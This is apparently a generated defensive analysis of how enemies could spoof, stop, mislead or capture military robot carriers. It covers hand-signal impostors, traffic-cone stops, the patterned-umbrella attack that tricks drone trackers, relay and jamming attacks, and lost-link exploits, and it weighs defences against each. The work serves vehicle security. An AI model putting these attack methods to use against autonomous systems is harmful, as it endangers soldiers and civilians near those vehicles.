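The research described above contains no battlefield case of an enemy commanding a vehicle by hand signals. Sabouri reviewed security research from 2019 to 2025 relevant to four-legged robots and sorted attacks into six classes, none of them specific to hand signals. The lack of recorded cases is very weak evidence that such an attack has never happened, because researchers who study recognition and hacking don't usually record combat incidents. Enemies may also have had little opportunity, since no army is confirmed to have fielded a carrier that accepts hand signals. The attack is plausible and easy to test, but unproven in war.

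### Comparing the defences

Elliott and colleagues' general requirements for soldiers' equipment include preventing the enemy from using it. Each defence below does this in a different way.

| Defence | What an enemy needs to defeat it | Main cost to the squad |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated wrist sensor | A working device, or interference at close range | It needs a radio link, which jamming can cut |
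| Identity tag | A captured tag, or a place beside its wearer | The tag may reveal the soldier |
| Face recognition | A good likeness, or an authorised face in the same picture | It works poorly at a distance, in darkness and under equipment |
| Uniform recognition | The uniform | Almost none, but it gives little protection |
| Changing signals | One look at the current signal | Soldiers have to remember each change |
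| Confirmation by a second channel | Control of both channels | Orders take longer and fail if either channel fails |
| Limits on gesture orders | Nothing, but he can give only the permitted orders | The squad needs a controller for everything else |

**Worn sensors** give the best protection against a stranger while the radio works. A captured sensor remains dangerous until the squad revokes it, so each sensor should lock when its soldier takes it off. Software could also learn how each soldier moves. *Which One to Go* (2018) cites systems that identify people by combining a hand wave with body length, or a signature in the air with the face. Most of the research it describes focuses on accuracy and pays little attention to ease of use. A wounded or exhausted soldier may not move as he did when he enrolled, and he may need the carrier most.

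**Identity tags** can transmit a radio code or flash an infrared one. The code needs the same protection against replay as a radio command. A radio tag can show that an authorised soldier is nearby but not that he made the signal, a weakness it shares with the drone's face check. A flashing tag on the signalling arm would solve this, but an enemy with a night-vision device might see it.

**Uniform recognition** mainly prevents accidents with civilians. One robot in Elliott and colleagues' review, designed to work like a mine-detection dog, found its operator by body shape, posture and jacket. Anyone of similar build who wears the jacket might be mistaken for the operator. An army should not rely on this check in a war where both sides capture uniforms or wear similar ones.

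A squad can **change its signals** as soon as an enemy learns them. Boston University's *Opening Movements* makes this point about gestures used as passwords, which, unlike fingerprints, can be changed. Suppose a soldier begins each order with two secret gestures chosen from seven that the software distinguishes well. There are 49 possible pairs, so a single guess succeeds about 2% of the time. But an enemy who watches one order through binoculars knows the pair. The squad could use a new pair each time, much as a radio numbers its messages, if soldiers can remember the list under fire.

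The soldier could confirm a hand signal through a second channel, such as a button on his radio that he presses while signalling. An enemy would then need both the gesture and the radio. However, jamming would block the confirmation, so the vehicle could not act on the signal even though its camera could still see it. A spoken code word needs no radio, but the enemy can hear it and engine noise may drown it out.

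Designers could pair a camera with a wrist sensor that sends the vehicle a signed record of the wearer's arm movement. The vehicle would accept an order only if the camera saw the same movement at the same moment, so an enemy could not command it by standing beside the leader and signalling. This idea is based on reasoning alone, and it too fails when jamming cuts the radio.

**Limiting what gestures can order** is the only one of these defences that still helps after an enemy has passed every check. A carrier could accept "stop", "follow" and a slow "forward" by gesture but require an authenticated controller to set a destination, change the leader or release an emergency stop. It could also obey some signals only while the soldier repeats them. In Taylor and colleagues' analysis, 12.5% of the Army's signals work this way, including "move forward". An impostor would then have to stay in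 view and keep signalling, and the carrier would stop when the squad drove him off.

### Stop for anyone, move for a few

A designer could let anyone stop the carrier but let only authorised soldiers move it. Anyone who sees the carrier about to crush someone's leg should be able to halt it, including a medic from another unit or a civilian.

The unequal rule also suits the kind of errors that identity checks make. The drone's check rejected its own operator in 19.3% of frames in flight. A rejected "move" signal matters little because the soldier can repeat it, but a carrier at 5 km/h travels 1.4 m for every second that a "stop" is delayed. A radio emergency stop isn't a complete substitute. In one university building with many Wi-Fi access points, Salih and colleagues' drone repeatedly lost its connection, and its emergency stop failed once.

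In the earlier example, suppose that half of the 1.8 false commands an hour are "stop" and half are "move", and that none come from authorised soldiers. If the carrier checks identity only for "move", it makes 0.9 false stops and 0.009 false movements an hour. Over an eight-hour patrol, that is about seven unnecessary halts, and a false movement on roughly one patrol in 14. This is a good trade-off on a training ground, but under enemy drones, seven halts could lead to the loss of the squad's carrier.

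The rule also gives the enemy an easy way to disable the vehicle. Ignoring his hand signals would not completely solve this, since he could still block the carrier by stepping into its path, as a man did to a driverless taxi in an incident reported by 404 Media. But a gesture works from further away, so he could raise an arm at the edge of a wood 50 m off, then disappear.

One compromise is for the carrier to obey an unauthorised stop signal only briefly. It could halt for ten seconds, alert its operator, and continue unless an authorised soldier confirms the stop or the sensors detect something in the way. If it ignored unauthorised stop signals for the next minute, an enemy could hold it for at most ten seconds in every 70, or about 14% of the time. However, it might start again with a casualty under its wheels whom the sensors had missed, and it would ignore a genuine warning from a stranger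 during that minute.

The right setting therefore depends on where the carrier is. Among civilians or on a training ground, it should stop for anyone and stay stopped until an authorised soldier restarts it. Near the enemy, the squad leader might choose the temporary stop, or have the carrier obey "stop" only from the squad. He should choose the setting before the patrol through an authenticated controller, so that an enemy can't change it by gesture. At least two soldiers need the authority to restart the carrier, because otherwise one casualty could leave it stuck where the enemy stopped it.

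## People and objects that stop the vehicle or lead it away

An enemy can stop a carrier without knowing its hand signals if the carrier brakes for anyone in its path. Collision-avoidance software continually calculates the ground that the vehicle will cover before it can stop, and brakes if the sensors detect a person or a solid object there. Suppose a carrier travels at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s), takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². It covers 1.4 m while reacting and another 1.3 m while braking. With a safety margin of 1 m, it has to brake for anyone less than about 4 m ahead.

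This rule applies regardless of who the person is or what he wants. If the software misses someone, he may die, while an unnecessary stop on a city street usually delays the car by about a minute. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* quotes Ziwen Wan, who studied driverless cars at the University of California, Irvine, as saying that developers can therefore make the software behave "as conservatively as possible". Near the front, an unnecessary stop can lead to the loss of the vehicle, so Bates and Akram rated walking in front of a vehicle as a high risk.

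### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 a protest group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car with a cone on it switched on its flashing orange lights and stayed where it was. The protesters stopped dozens of cars within weeks. Mission Local, whose reporter went out with them, reported that they stopped about ten on their best night and sometimes stopped the same car more than once. The cars were in ordinary service on public roads, and the protesters needed no technical knowledge to stop them.

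These reports do not establish why the cones worked. Mission Local wrote that the cars treated a cone as a sign of an emergency, but Waymo called the group's understanding of its cars incorrect, and neither company answered NPR's questions about it. The software may instead have detected a solid object too close to the car. If the first explanation is right, a carrier that was not trained to recognize cones might ignore one, but if the second is right, a rucksack or a branch would stop it just as well. An army can test this by trying several objects.

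A cone on the bonnet also moves with the car, so the car can't get away from it by steering or reversing. KQED describes the car as frozen until someone removes the cone, while KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* says a technician has to reset it. If a military carrier also needs a technician to reset it, a soldier can't get it moving again just by removing the object.

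Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. Cruise warned of traffic congestion. The protesters said company crews could reach a stopped car in as little as ten minutes. Even that fast a response could give an enemy time to empty a carrier. A stopped car can also be attacked, as in February 2024, when a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo car. The company again turned to local safety officials. According to Fortune (2024), it was unclear whether celebrations had got out of hand or the crowd was hostile to robotaxis.

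Stopping can endanger other people too. KQED reported that the city's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars obstructed rescue work, and some of the cars did not move for the crews. A carrier that stops on a narrow track could block a vehicle bringing out the wounded.

### Five ways to respond to a person in the way

When a person is in its way, a carrier can stop, steer around them, reverse, call its operator or continue. The table compares these responses for four kinds of people, based only on reasoning.

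| Response | Civilian | Friendly soldier | Surrendering soldier | Enemy attempting capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Safe | Safe, but may leave him exposed beside a stationary vehicle | Safe, but there may be nobody to take him prisoner | Gives him the time he needs |
| Steer round | Safe if there is room | Safe if there is room, unless he is warning of a mine | Safe if there is room, but leaves him without a captor | May work if he is alone |
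| Reverse | May hit someone behind | May hit a squad member behind | Safe if the way back is clear | Fails if a second man stands behind |
| Call the operator | The operator can wait for him to move | The operator may recognise him | The operator can judge his intention | The operator can send help, unless the enemy jams the link |
| Continue | May kill him | May kill him | May kill him, possibly unlawfully | May save the load if he jumps aside |

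Driving on makes sense only if the person in the way is an enemy, which the carrier would have to determine first. Suppose 1,000 people step in front of an army's carriers in a year, and ten of them are enemies attempting capture. If recognition software correctly identified 95% of the enemies and wrongly labeled 2% of everyone else as an enemy, it would flag an average of 9.5 enemies and 19.8 other people (990 × 0.02). If the carriers drove at everyone flagged, about two-thirds of those people would be civilians, friendly soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender.

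A vehicle may not have room to steer round a person. If a carrier 1.5 m wide meets a person 0.5 m wide in the middle of a 3 m track, it has only 1.25 m on either side of him, so it can't pass without driving onto the verge, which may be soft or mined. Reversing is more promising on such a track, but a carrier often has soldiers behind it, and many vehicles have less sensor coverage to the rear than to the front.

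Ignoring people in certain zones, as Bates and Akram suggest, would endanger the squad, whose members are usually the people closest to its carrier. They alternatively suggest stopping only for someone who shows signs of surrender, but an enemy who learned of this rule could stop the vehicle by showing those signs.

The carrier should probably stop for everyone, alert the operator at once, and then back away or steer round them if its sensors find enough clear space. Only a person should be able to order it forward when someone is in its path, and only at a crawl. This means losing some carriers to avoid killing people by mistake. It also works poorly if the operator is watching several vehicles or has lost the link, so on a route where capture is likely, an escort may be more useful than any stopping rule.

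### What happened in the January 2026 surrender

On 27 January 2026 the Ukrainian company DevDroid reported that one of its machine-gun robots, the Droid TW-7.62, had captured three Russian soldiers (Litnarovych, *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*). The Lowy Institute places the surrender near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. The company's video shows the men, one of whom was covered in blood, approaching the robot with their arms raised and lying down in the snow.

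A person controlled the robot remotely, according to Litnarovych, the Lowy Institute and the Greek news site Enikos, which adds that an aerial drone was watching. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) instead calls it an "autonomous combat machine", perhaps because the robot has software that helps to detect targets.

DevDroid's research director, Oleg Fedorishin, suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were also nearby, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, but military units don't give the company full details of their operations. He thought a robot suited the task because a man who pretends to surrender may attack the soldiers who approach him or detonate a grenade, while with a robot he would only "destroy some metal". If the robot were a carrier full of ammunition with its squad close by, the same attack could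 also harm the soldiers.

This may not have been the first such surrender. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) reports the brigade's claim that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast surrendered in July 2025, when a robot approached their dugout after other robots had exploded there. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which had an interest in publicising them.

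### Surrender as a physical cue

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines surrender as an act that clearly expresses an intention to stop fighting. Soldiers may put their hands up, throw away their weapons, raise a white flag or show this intention "in any other suitable fashion". No list of poses and objects can cover that last category, which is a problem for software. The men in the January video wore white uniforms, so a detector that looked for white cloth might have registered a surrender whenever they were in view, even before they raised their hands.

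A carrier that accepts hand signals might also classify a raised arm as an order to halt. It would stop either way, but after classifying the gesture as an order, it might wait for another signal from a man who has no authority to give one.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) describes recognizing surrender as a profound and little-studied problem for autonomous weapons. DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, explains that Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacking someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. That person loses this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

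An unarmed carrier can avoid most of the problem of recognising surrender if it never drives at anyone, because it will treat a surrendering soldier correctly without recognising that he is surrendering. It would need to recognise surrender only if its army allowed it to drive at enemies. The duty not to attack a surrendering soldier gives him no right to the vehicle. A carrier that stops for raised hands can back away, and it should not unlock its load or accept his orders.

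### Feigned surrender and the law

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that he is entitled to legal protection, or must give it to someone else, while intending to betray that belief. Feigned surrender is one of the treaty's examples. The article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation.

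The table applies the rule to an enemy who raises his hands to stop a carrier.

| What happens next | Does the rule against perfidy apply? |
|---|---|
| The operator halts the carrier to spare him, and he uses the halt to shoot a squad member | Yes |
| Software alone halts the carrier, and he uses the halt to shoot a squad member | Lawyers disagree |
| He takes an empty carrier and harms nobody | Probably not |

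Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that Article 37 covers harm to people, so it does not prohibit a deception that leads only to the destruction of an object such as a car. Price (2020) adds that in legal language an army "seizes" an object but "captures" a person. Other rules may still apply. Misusing a flag of truce is unlawful even if it only causes a delay, although raised hands are not a flag of truce. The ICRC's definition is broader and forbids feigning surrender without mentioning the result.

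The second answer depends on whether a machine can have "confidence" in a signal. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that its experts split over a similar case. An attacker sends a false software update to an official's pacemaker, which accepts it as genuine and later kills him. The majority considered this perfidy, but a minority disagreed because no person had been deceived.

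Price agrees with the minority because Article 37 refers to what an adversary believes, and computers process information without believing anything. The International Criminal Court's description of the crime also requires that "one or more persons" be deceived. He argues that a wider rule is unnecessary because other rules already protect civilians, medical units and recognised emblems.

Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) gives more weight to the purpose of the rule, which is to keep signals of protection trustworthy. Software that holds back an attack because of a false signal has relied on that signal in practice, whether or not it believes anything. The article describes a "compliance paradox" in which an army's machines become easier to exploit the more reliably they respect signs of protection. Without a prohibition, armies would therefore have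 a reason to make their machines ignore those signs. The argument still applies only to deception that harms people, so it would not cover the theft of an empty carrier.

Velenczei, one of the three writers of that article, had been more doubtful less than a year earlier. Her *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) concluded that under current understandings an autonomous system could hardly be the victim of perfidy, if at all. She thought the case was easier to make for a remotely operated system, because the enemy then deceives its human operator. The January robot was remotely operated.

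Price's reading fits the treaty's wording better, while the reading in the Lieber Institute's article better fits its purpose. This dispute gives the squad a reason to have the carrier call a human operator whenever someone appears to surrender. The operator can notice a hidden weapon or a second man in the trees, and involving him would also make the legal position clearer if the surrender proved false.

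### How a carrier chooses and keeps its leader

A stopped carrier stays where the squad can still recover it. But an enemy may be able to lead away a carrier in follow mode if it misidentifies him as its leader.

The carrier must first identify its leader. A soldier selects the leader on a screen, stands in a set place in front of the camera, or carries a tag that the carrier recognises. If the leader is another vehicle, the carrier may look for its shape or a marking on its rear, or receive its position by radio. A mistake at this stage affects every later step, so the carrier should show the operator which leader it has selected and wait for confirmation.

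A visual tracker then has to find the same leader in every new image. According to *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), modern trackers on drones keep a reference image of the target and compare it with each new image. They propose several boxes that might contain the target, give each a confidence score and follow the box with the highest score.

This method can fail without any attack. Suppose a leader in plain view scores 0.9 and the soldier beside him scores 0.6. When a tree hides most of the leader, his score falls to 0.4, and the carrier follows the other soldier. If the software then updates its reference image to match the other soldier, the real leader may score lower when he reappears. An enemy in similar clothing could exploit this weakness by walking into view at the leader's pace while the leader is out of sight.

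Designers can reduce the risk by having the carrier stop when no candidate scores well, or when two score almost equally. They can also add re-identification, which compares a person who reappears with images of the leader stored before he disappeared. It usually relies on clothing, build and equipment, but soldiers in the same squad look much alike in all three. A distinctive patch would help the software recognize the leader, but it would also make him easier for the enemy to identify.

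Rare errors add up over a patrol. If something hides the leader once a minute and the carrier picks the wrong person after 1% of these interruptions, the chance of at least one error in an hour is 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). This assumes that the errors are independent, but in thick woodland or a crowded trench they would probably cluster.

### Patterned umbrellas against tracking drones

At a security conference in February 2026, Xie and colleagues presented an attack on the way tracking drones keep their distance. Many drones estimate distance from the size of the box their software draws around the target. If the box shrinks, the software registers the target as moving away, and the drone flies closer. The researchers printed umbrellas with patterns that made the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person.

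The effect follows from simple geometry. An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so:

new distance = old distance × (height of the false target ÷ height of the real one)

Suppose a drone follows a person 1.8 m tall from 10 m away, and the tracker switches to a printed figure 0.9 m tall. The drone approaches until the figure looks as tall as the person did, at 10 × (0.9 ÷ 1.8) = 5 m. A more elaborate pattern contained smaller and smaller shapes for the tracker to lock on to as the drone came closer.

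In the first physical tests, the researchers knew the tracking software. For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m until the box was back to its original size. Every trial ended within 9 m, the assumed range of a net gun, but this means little because some had started closer than that. The results for the elaborate pattern are more convincing because it brought the drone to within 0.5 m in every trial against both trackers the researchers had designed it for, while the simpler patterns never did.

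They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their software worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 8 of 10 |

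The only umbrella that worked on these drones had a simple pattern that looked roughly like a standing person. The DJI Mini's display showed its tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella, which supports the researchers' explanation. They suspect the other two drones crashed more easily because their software checks the tracking state less carefully.

An enemy can't use this attack directly on a squad's carrier, because the drone was following the person under the umbrella, while a carrier follows a friendly soldier. The enemy would first have to become the carrier's leader, or place a pattern where the tracker might switch to it as the leader walked past. A carrier that measures distance with lidar or stereo cameras would also detect that the leader had not moved away. The attack matters most for a cheap carrier with a single camera, which might run into its leader if it misjudged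 his size.

Earlier researchers used television screens, printed sheets and projectors to make trackers lose or shift their target. Xie and colleagues consider these methods impractical outdoors, partly because a drone can barely see a sheet of paper from above. Visibility is less of a problem for a carrier, whose camera is near the ground and may pass within a few metres of a tree or wall.

The defences tested did not solve the problem. One, which checks whether the tracker's box moves as a person would, detected 60.7% of ordinary attacks on average but only 2.8% of those designed to evade it. Another compares the box with a separate person detector and with the person's pose. It raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases against the evasive attacks, but also in 66.3% of cases when someone held an ordinary umbrella. A soldier who puts on a rain cape might cause the same kind of false alarm.

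### Tags that measure distance

A radio tag lets the carrier recognise its leader without relying on his appearance. Some tags also let it measure how far away he is. The carrier sends a message, the tag replies, and the carrier subtracts the time the tag needs to reply to find how long the signal travelled. Radio waves cover about 0.3 m in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so if the signal takes 67 nanoseconds to travel there and back, the leader is about 10 m away.

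An enemy could try to relay messages between the carrier and a leader who is out of range, so that the replies appear to come from the enemy's position. But relaying takes time, and a delay of 100 nanoseconds makes the leader appear 15 m (0.3 × 100 ÷ 2) farther away than they really are. A carrier that accepts a leader only within 20 m would therefore often reject the relayed signal. This protection fails if the tag estimates distance from signal strength, because an amplifier can make a distant tag seem close. It also fails if the enemy can predict the tag's reply and send it early, so each reply has to depend on a secret key and a fresh random number.

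These limits follow from how radio ranging works, and trees, bodies and steel vehicles can distort the measurements. An army should ask the manufacturer for test results from the terrain where it will use the carrier. To find direction as well as distance, the carrier needs several antennas, or it can match the distance to a person its camera detects.

Matching the two can prevent many wrong choices. In the earlier example, the carrier picked the wrong person after 1% of interruptions. If the wrong person is at the leader's distance in one case out of five, the tag reveals the error in the other four. The error rate then falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one error in an hour falls from 45% to 11%. The remaining errors mostly involve soldiers close to the leader, and following one of them for a few steps does little harm.

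An enemy can jam a tag or take it from a wounded leader, just as with a worn gesture sensor. If the carrier loses the tag's signal, it should stop or ask for confirmation before relying on the camera alone.

### How a convoy repeats its leader's error

In a convoy, one mistaken vehicle can mislead all those behind it. Northeastern University's *CONVOY* describes a research project on convoys of crewed and autonomous vehicles. It warns that an attack on the autonomous vehicles could confuse the people in the convoy as well as cause unsafe driving. It describes the project's aims but gives no results, so the calculations below are illustrative.

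In the simplest design, each vehicle follows the one in front, so small errors add up along the line. If every follower cuts a bend by 0.3 m more than the vehicle ahead of it, the fourth follower is 1.2 m inside the leader's path and the fifth is 1.5 m inside it. In a 4 m lane cleared through a minefield, a vehicle 1.5 m wide has 1.25 m to spare on each side when it drives down the middle. If the leader does so, the fourth follower would stay in the lane by 5 cm and the fifth would leave it.

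Designers can prevent this build-up by having the leader record its path and send it to every follower. But then all the followers depend on the leader's estimate of its own position. If a spoofer has shifted that estimate 20 m to one side and the followers' own estimates are correct, the followers will drive 20 m to that side of the leader's real path. Each follower should compare the recorded path with what it can observe, such as the vehicle ahead or fresh wheel tracks, and stop if the two don't match.

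A person on foot can also split a convoy. If he steps out in front of the third vehicle, it brakes, and those behind it stop too. The first two may drive on, and at 15 km/h they would be 125 m away after 30 seconds. The third vehicle might then lose track of the one it was following and start following another, such as a civilian lorry that has pulled into the gap. Halting the whole convoy whenever one vehicle stops prevents the split, but it lets one person stop every vehicle. Where an ambush is likely, the convoy commander may prefer to keep the front vehicles moving and send an escort back.

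Route limits restrict how far a false leader can take a vehicle. Before a mission, the operator marks a corridor on the map, and the carrier stops and raises an alert if it is about to leave that corridor. If the corridor extends 50 m either side of the planned route, an impostor leading the carrier away at a right angle to the route at 5 km/h would reach the edge in 36 seconds. If the impostor stayed inside the corridor, a limit on how long or how far the carrier can travel without confirmation from the squad would stop it.

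The carrier can enforce the corridor only if it can determine its position, so it should use wheel and inertial sensors as well as satellite navigation. A squad under fire may have to leave the planned route, so its leader needs to be able to widen the corridor quickly from an authenticated controller. Otherwise the carrier will stop at the corridor's edge while the squad runs for cover.

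## What the vehicle does when it loses control or is captured

A vehicle that loses its command link can follow only the instructions it was given beforehand, known as its lost-link behaviour. Many of Ukraine's ground robots seem to have very simple instructions. A robot that loses its signal stops obeying, according to the Czech news report *Ukrajinský robot uhnul ruskému FPV dronu smykem na hlíně* (Centrum.cz, 2026). *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) lists continuing or returning without a link among the functions that developers are still working on. For now, losing the video link can leave a vehicle stranded in a crater or on an open road.

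### Five lost-link behaviours

An enemy who knows how a carrier responds when its link fails can trigger that response by jamming the link. Bates and Akram warn that an enemy could exploit a vehicle whose safe setting is to return to base, or to stay still until everything works again. They call for research into safer ways for vehicles to fail in a hostile environment. The table extends their warning, based on reasoning alone.

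| Behaviour | When it suits | What an enemy could do if he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay | The squad is close, or the vehicle doesn't know where it is | Jam the link where he can fire on the vehicle or reach it |
| Wait for a set time | Most breaks are short | Jam for slightly longer than that time |
| Return the way it came | The track behind is probably clear | Mine the track behind it, or follow it to the squad |
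| Continue to a waypoint | The load is urgent and the route is simple | Jam the link so that nobody can intervene, then spoof its position |
| Accept another operator | A second operator has a better radio path | Jam the first operator, then offer a captured controller as the second |

**Stopping** is the usual choice for civilian vehicles. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021) describes field tests of a driverless truck that follows a crewed one. The follower was supposed to make an emergency stop when a technician cut both radios between the trucks. If it lost only satellite navigation, it was supposed to hold its lane for at least 45 seconds and begin to stop within a minute. But *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that a driver close behind can't anticipate this kind of braking and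 may hit the vehicle. A column of carriers on a narrow track would have the same problem.

**Waiting** does little harm when the break in communications is short. The US Navy patent *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots* suggests waiting about ten seconds, because a robot bouncing over rough ground can lose its signal for a moment. Longer breaks can also end well. In March 2026 a Ukrainian Bizon robot travelled about 12 km each way to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk. An attack drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but according to Bidochko the soldier survived.

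**Returning** the way it came often restores a robot's link, since it had a signal a short way back. The Navy's method stores the operator's last few seconds of commands and reverses them, newest first, without satellite navigation, maps or cameras. However, the robot may lose the link again at the same spot. Ulam and Arkin's 2004 study, *When Good Comms Go Bad*, simulated pairs of robots crossing two military training towns.

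| What both robots did when they lost contact | Robots that reached their goal | Time to restore contact (simulation steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Made no attempt to restore it | 95% | 140 |
| Retraced their routes | 34% | 80 |
| Moved towards each other's last known position | 98% | 69 |
| Looked for higher ground | 46% | 474 |

In the simulation, retracing the route restored contact quickly but made most missions fail. Two robots that had passed an obstacle on opposite sides would back up until contact returned, set off again on the same routes and lose contact again. The simulation had no enemy and the robots could navigate by themselves, and both conditions favour carrying on over retracing. The lesson for a carrier is not to automatically resume the route on which it lost its link.

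**Continuing** requires the most judgement from the vehicle. In a fictional story in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a UGV carrying an unconscious soldier enters an area without communications. The UGV weighs its options against the commander's intent and relaxes some of its instructions to complete the evacuation. The story explains why an army might want this behaviour, but it isn't evidence that a vehicle can do it.

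**Handing over control** requires a second operator whose controller the vehicle already recognises. The squad should name that person before the mission. If vehicles accepted any controller in the army, the enemy could use one captured controller to take over any vehicle it managed to jam.

### Which conditions should decide

Designers of uncrewed aircraft often base the aircraft's response on what has failed. Under the scheme in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), an aircraft hovers during a brief outage and returns to base if it has permanently lost its link but can still navigate. If it has lost both its link and its position, it lands. For a ground carrier, the equivalent of landing is to stop, but a stationary carrier may be in full view of enemy drones.

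*DesCert* (2022), a project on certifying aircraft software, adds a test of whether the restored link is reliable. After losing its link, the aircraft flies to a preset point, and it resumes its mission only if the connection then holds for five seconds. It also counts the interruptions and returns to its launch point after the third. This limit would end the cycle that Ulam and Arkin observed, but an enemy who knew the rule could send the aircraft home with three short bursts of jamming.

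The operator may also know in advance that the link will fail. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes an underground robotics competition in which the winning team's supervisor could give a walking robot a time allowance for exploring out of contact. When the allowance ran out, the robot headed home. If it had no allowance, it backtracked as soon as it lost contact and kept going until the connection returned.

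A squad leader could make a similar choice before each run, based on whether the load can wait, whether anyone is watching the track behind, and how soon a soldier could reach the vehicle. A carrier with a casualty on board may have to keep moving where one with spare batteries could stop. The leader should also vary the waiting time and the meeting point, so that an enemy who has watched one failure can't predict the next. But Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that some operators used the same supply route for half a year.

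### A carrier 800 m away with a doubtful position

In a hypothetical example, a carrier is 800 m from its squad, driving at 5 km/h along a track 4 m wide, when its link fails. Its satellite receiver and wheel sensors give positions 30 m apart. The link was last strong 50 m back, before the track passed behind a ridge. The carrier can't determine whether the ridge or a jammer cut the link.

The first policy is to **stop and wait**. The carrier only needs to detect that the link has failed and that it can brake safely.

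The second is to **wait ten seconds, reverse a short way, then stop**. To do this, the carrier needs a record of its recent path from its wheel and inertial sensors, and rear sensors that can detect a person. It doesn't need a satellite position and shouldn't use one, because it could drive off the track if the position were 30 m wrong.

The reversing distance needs a limit because the recorded path is not exact. Suppose the sideways error grows by 2% of the distance reversed. A carrier 1.5 m wide in the middle of the track has 1.25 m to spare on each side:

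1.25 m ÷ 0.02 = 62.5 m

A limit of 60 m therefore keeps the vehicle on the track. Over the full 800 m the error would reach 16 m, so the vehicle couldn't get home this way unless it could recognise the track with its cameras or lidar. With the Navy's simpler method, it wouldn't even clear the ridge if it stored only ten seconds of commands, which cover about 14 m at this speed.

| What has happened | Stop and wait | Reverse up to 60 m, then stop |
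|---|---|---|
| The ridge blocks the link | Contact stays lost until someone moves. A soldier on foot needs about 12 minutes to reach the carrier | At 3 km/h in reverse, contact returns about 70 seconds after the failure |
| A jammer covers the whole area | The carrier stays in view until the jamming ends | The same, 60 m closer to the squad |
| An enemy has mined the track behind it and then jams the link | The carrier survives unless he attacks it where it stands | The carrier probably hits the mine |

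Reversing barely helps against the jammer. In free space, moving from 800 m to 740 m from the operator strengthens the operator's signal by a factor of only (800 ÷ 740)², or 1.17 (less than 1 dB).

The better policy therefore depends on what usually cuts the link. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, writes in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that his team's missions failed most often because of lost line of sight. Jamming is much heavier in Ukraine. The doubtful satellite position in this example also makes an attack more likely, though a ridge can block satellite signals too.

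Suppose the ridge causes seven of every ten such failures and lasting jamming causes three. Over ten failures, a squad has to send someone out ten times if its carrier stops, but only three times if it reverses. If one of those three carriers hits a mine, the squad has lost a vehicle but avoided seven walks of 800 m under enemy drones. Most squads would probably accept that. Stopping is better where the enemy can easily reach the track behind the carrier.

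Under either policy, a recovery party may look in the wrong place because the carrier's last reported satellite position could be off by 30 m. The carrier should send its wheel-based path with every status report so that the squad can compare it with the satellite position.

### Restoring control in stages

When a link returns, the carrier still has to verify who is using the link. An enemy may have captured the controller during the break, or may be imitating it. If the carrier was alone for an hour, someone may also have changed its software or attached a device to it. The following sequence is based on reasoning, not on a published trial.

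1. **Confirm the operator.** The carrier discards any commands left over from before the break and authenticates the controller with a fresh random number. The operator then enters a code, in case someone else is holding the controller. The carrier now accepts "stop" and sends video and status reports.
2. **Check the software.** A separate security chip compares the software with a signed record and lists the connected devices. A separate chip is necessary because a compromised computer could report that nothing has changed. If the check succeeds, the operator can drive slowly by video.
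3. **Check the position.** The operator matches a landmark in the video to the map, and the software confirms that the sensors agree with one another. The carrier then allows waypoints and follow mode.
4. **Inspect the vehicle.** A soldier looks for added hardware before the carrier rejoins other vehicles or anyone connects it to a workshop computer.

After a break of five seconds, the first step is probably enough. The full sequence is for a carrier that an enemy could have reached. If the first three steps took two minutes, a carrier moving at 10 km/h could have driven more than 300 m during the checks. The operator should therefore be able to drive slowly to nearby cover as soon as he has proved his identity, and complete the other checks there. An enemy with both the controller and the code could then drive the vehicle too, but only slowly and for a short distance.

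### What a captured carrier reveals

An enemy who takes a carrier also gets whatever its computers have stored.

| Stored item | How an enemy could use it | How to reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and past routes | To find the squad and its supply points | Load only the area needed, and delete each route after the mission |
| Secret keys | To read messages or send commands | Give each vehicle its own keys and cancel them after capture |
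| Video and other recordings | To identify soldiers and learn their routines | Keep only the last few minutes |
| Recognition and driving models | To practise deceiving other carriers | Encrypt them, but assume that he will eventually obtain a copy |

The recognition models are the hardest to protect, because the carrier can't drive itself without them. Updating the models after a capture helps only if the new version doesn't fail in the same ways.

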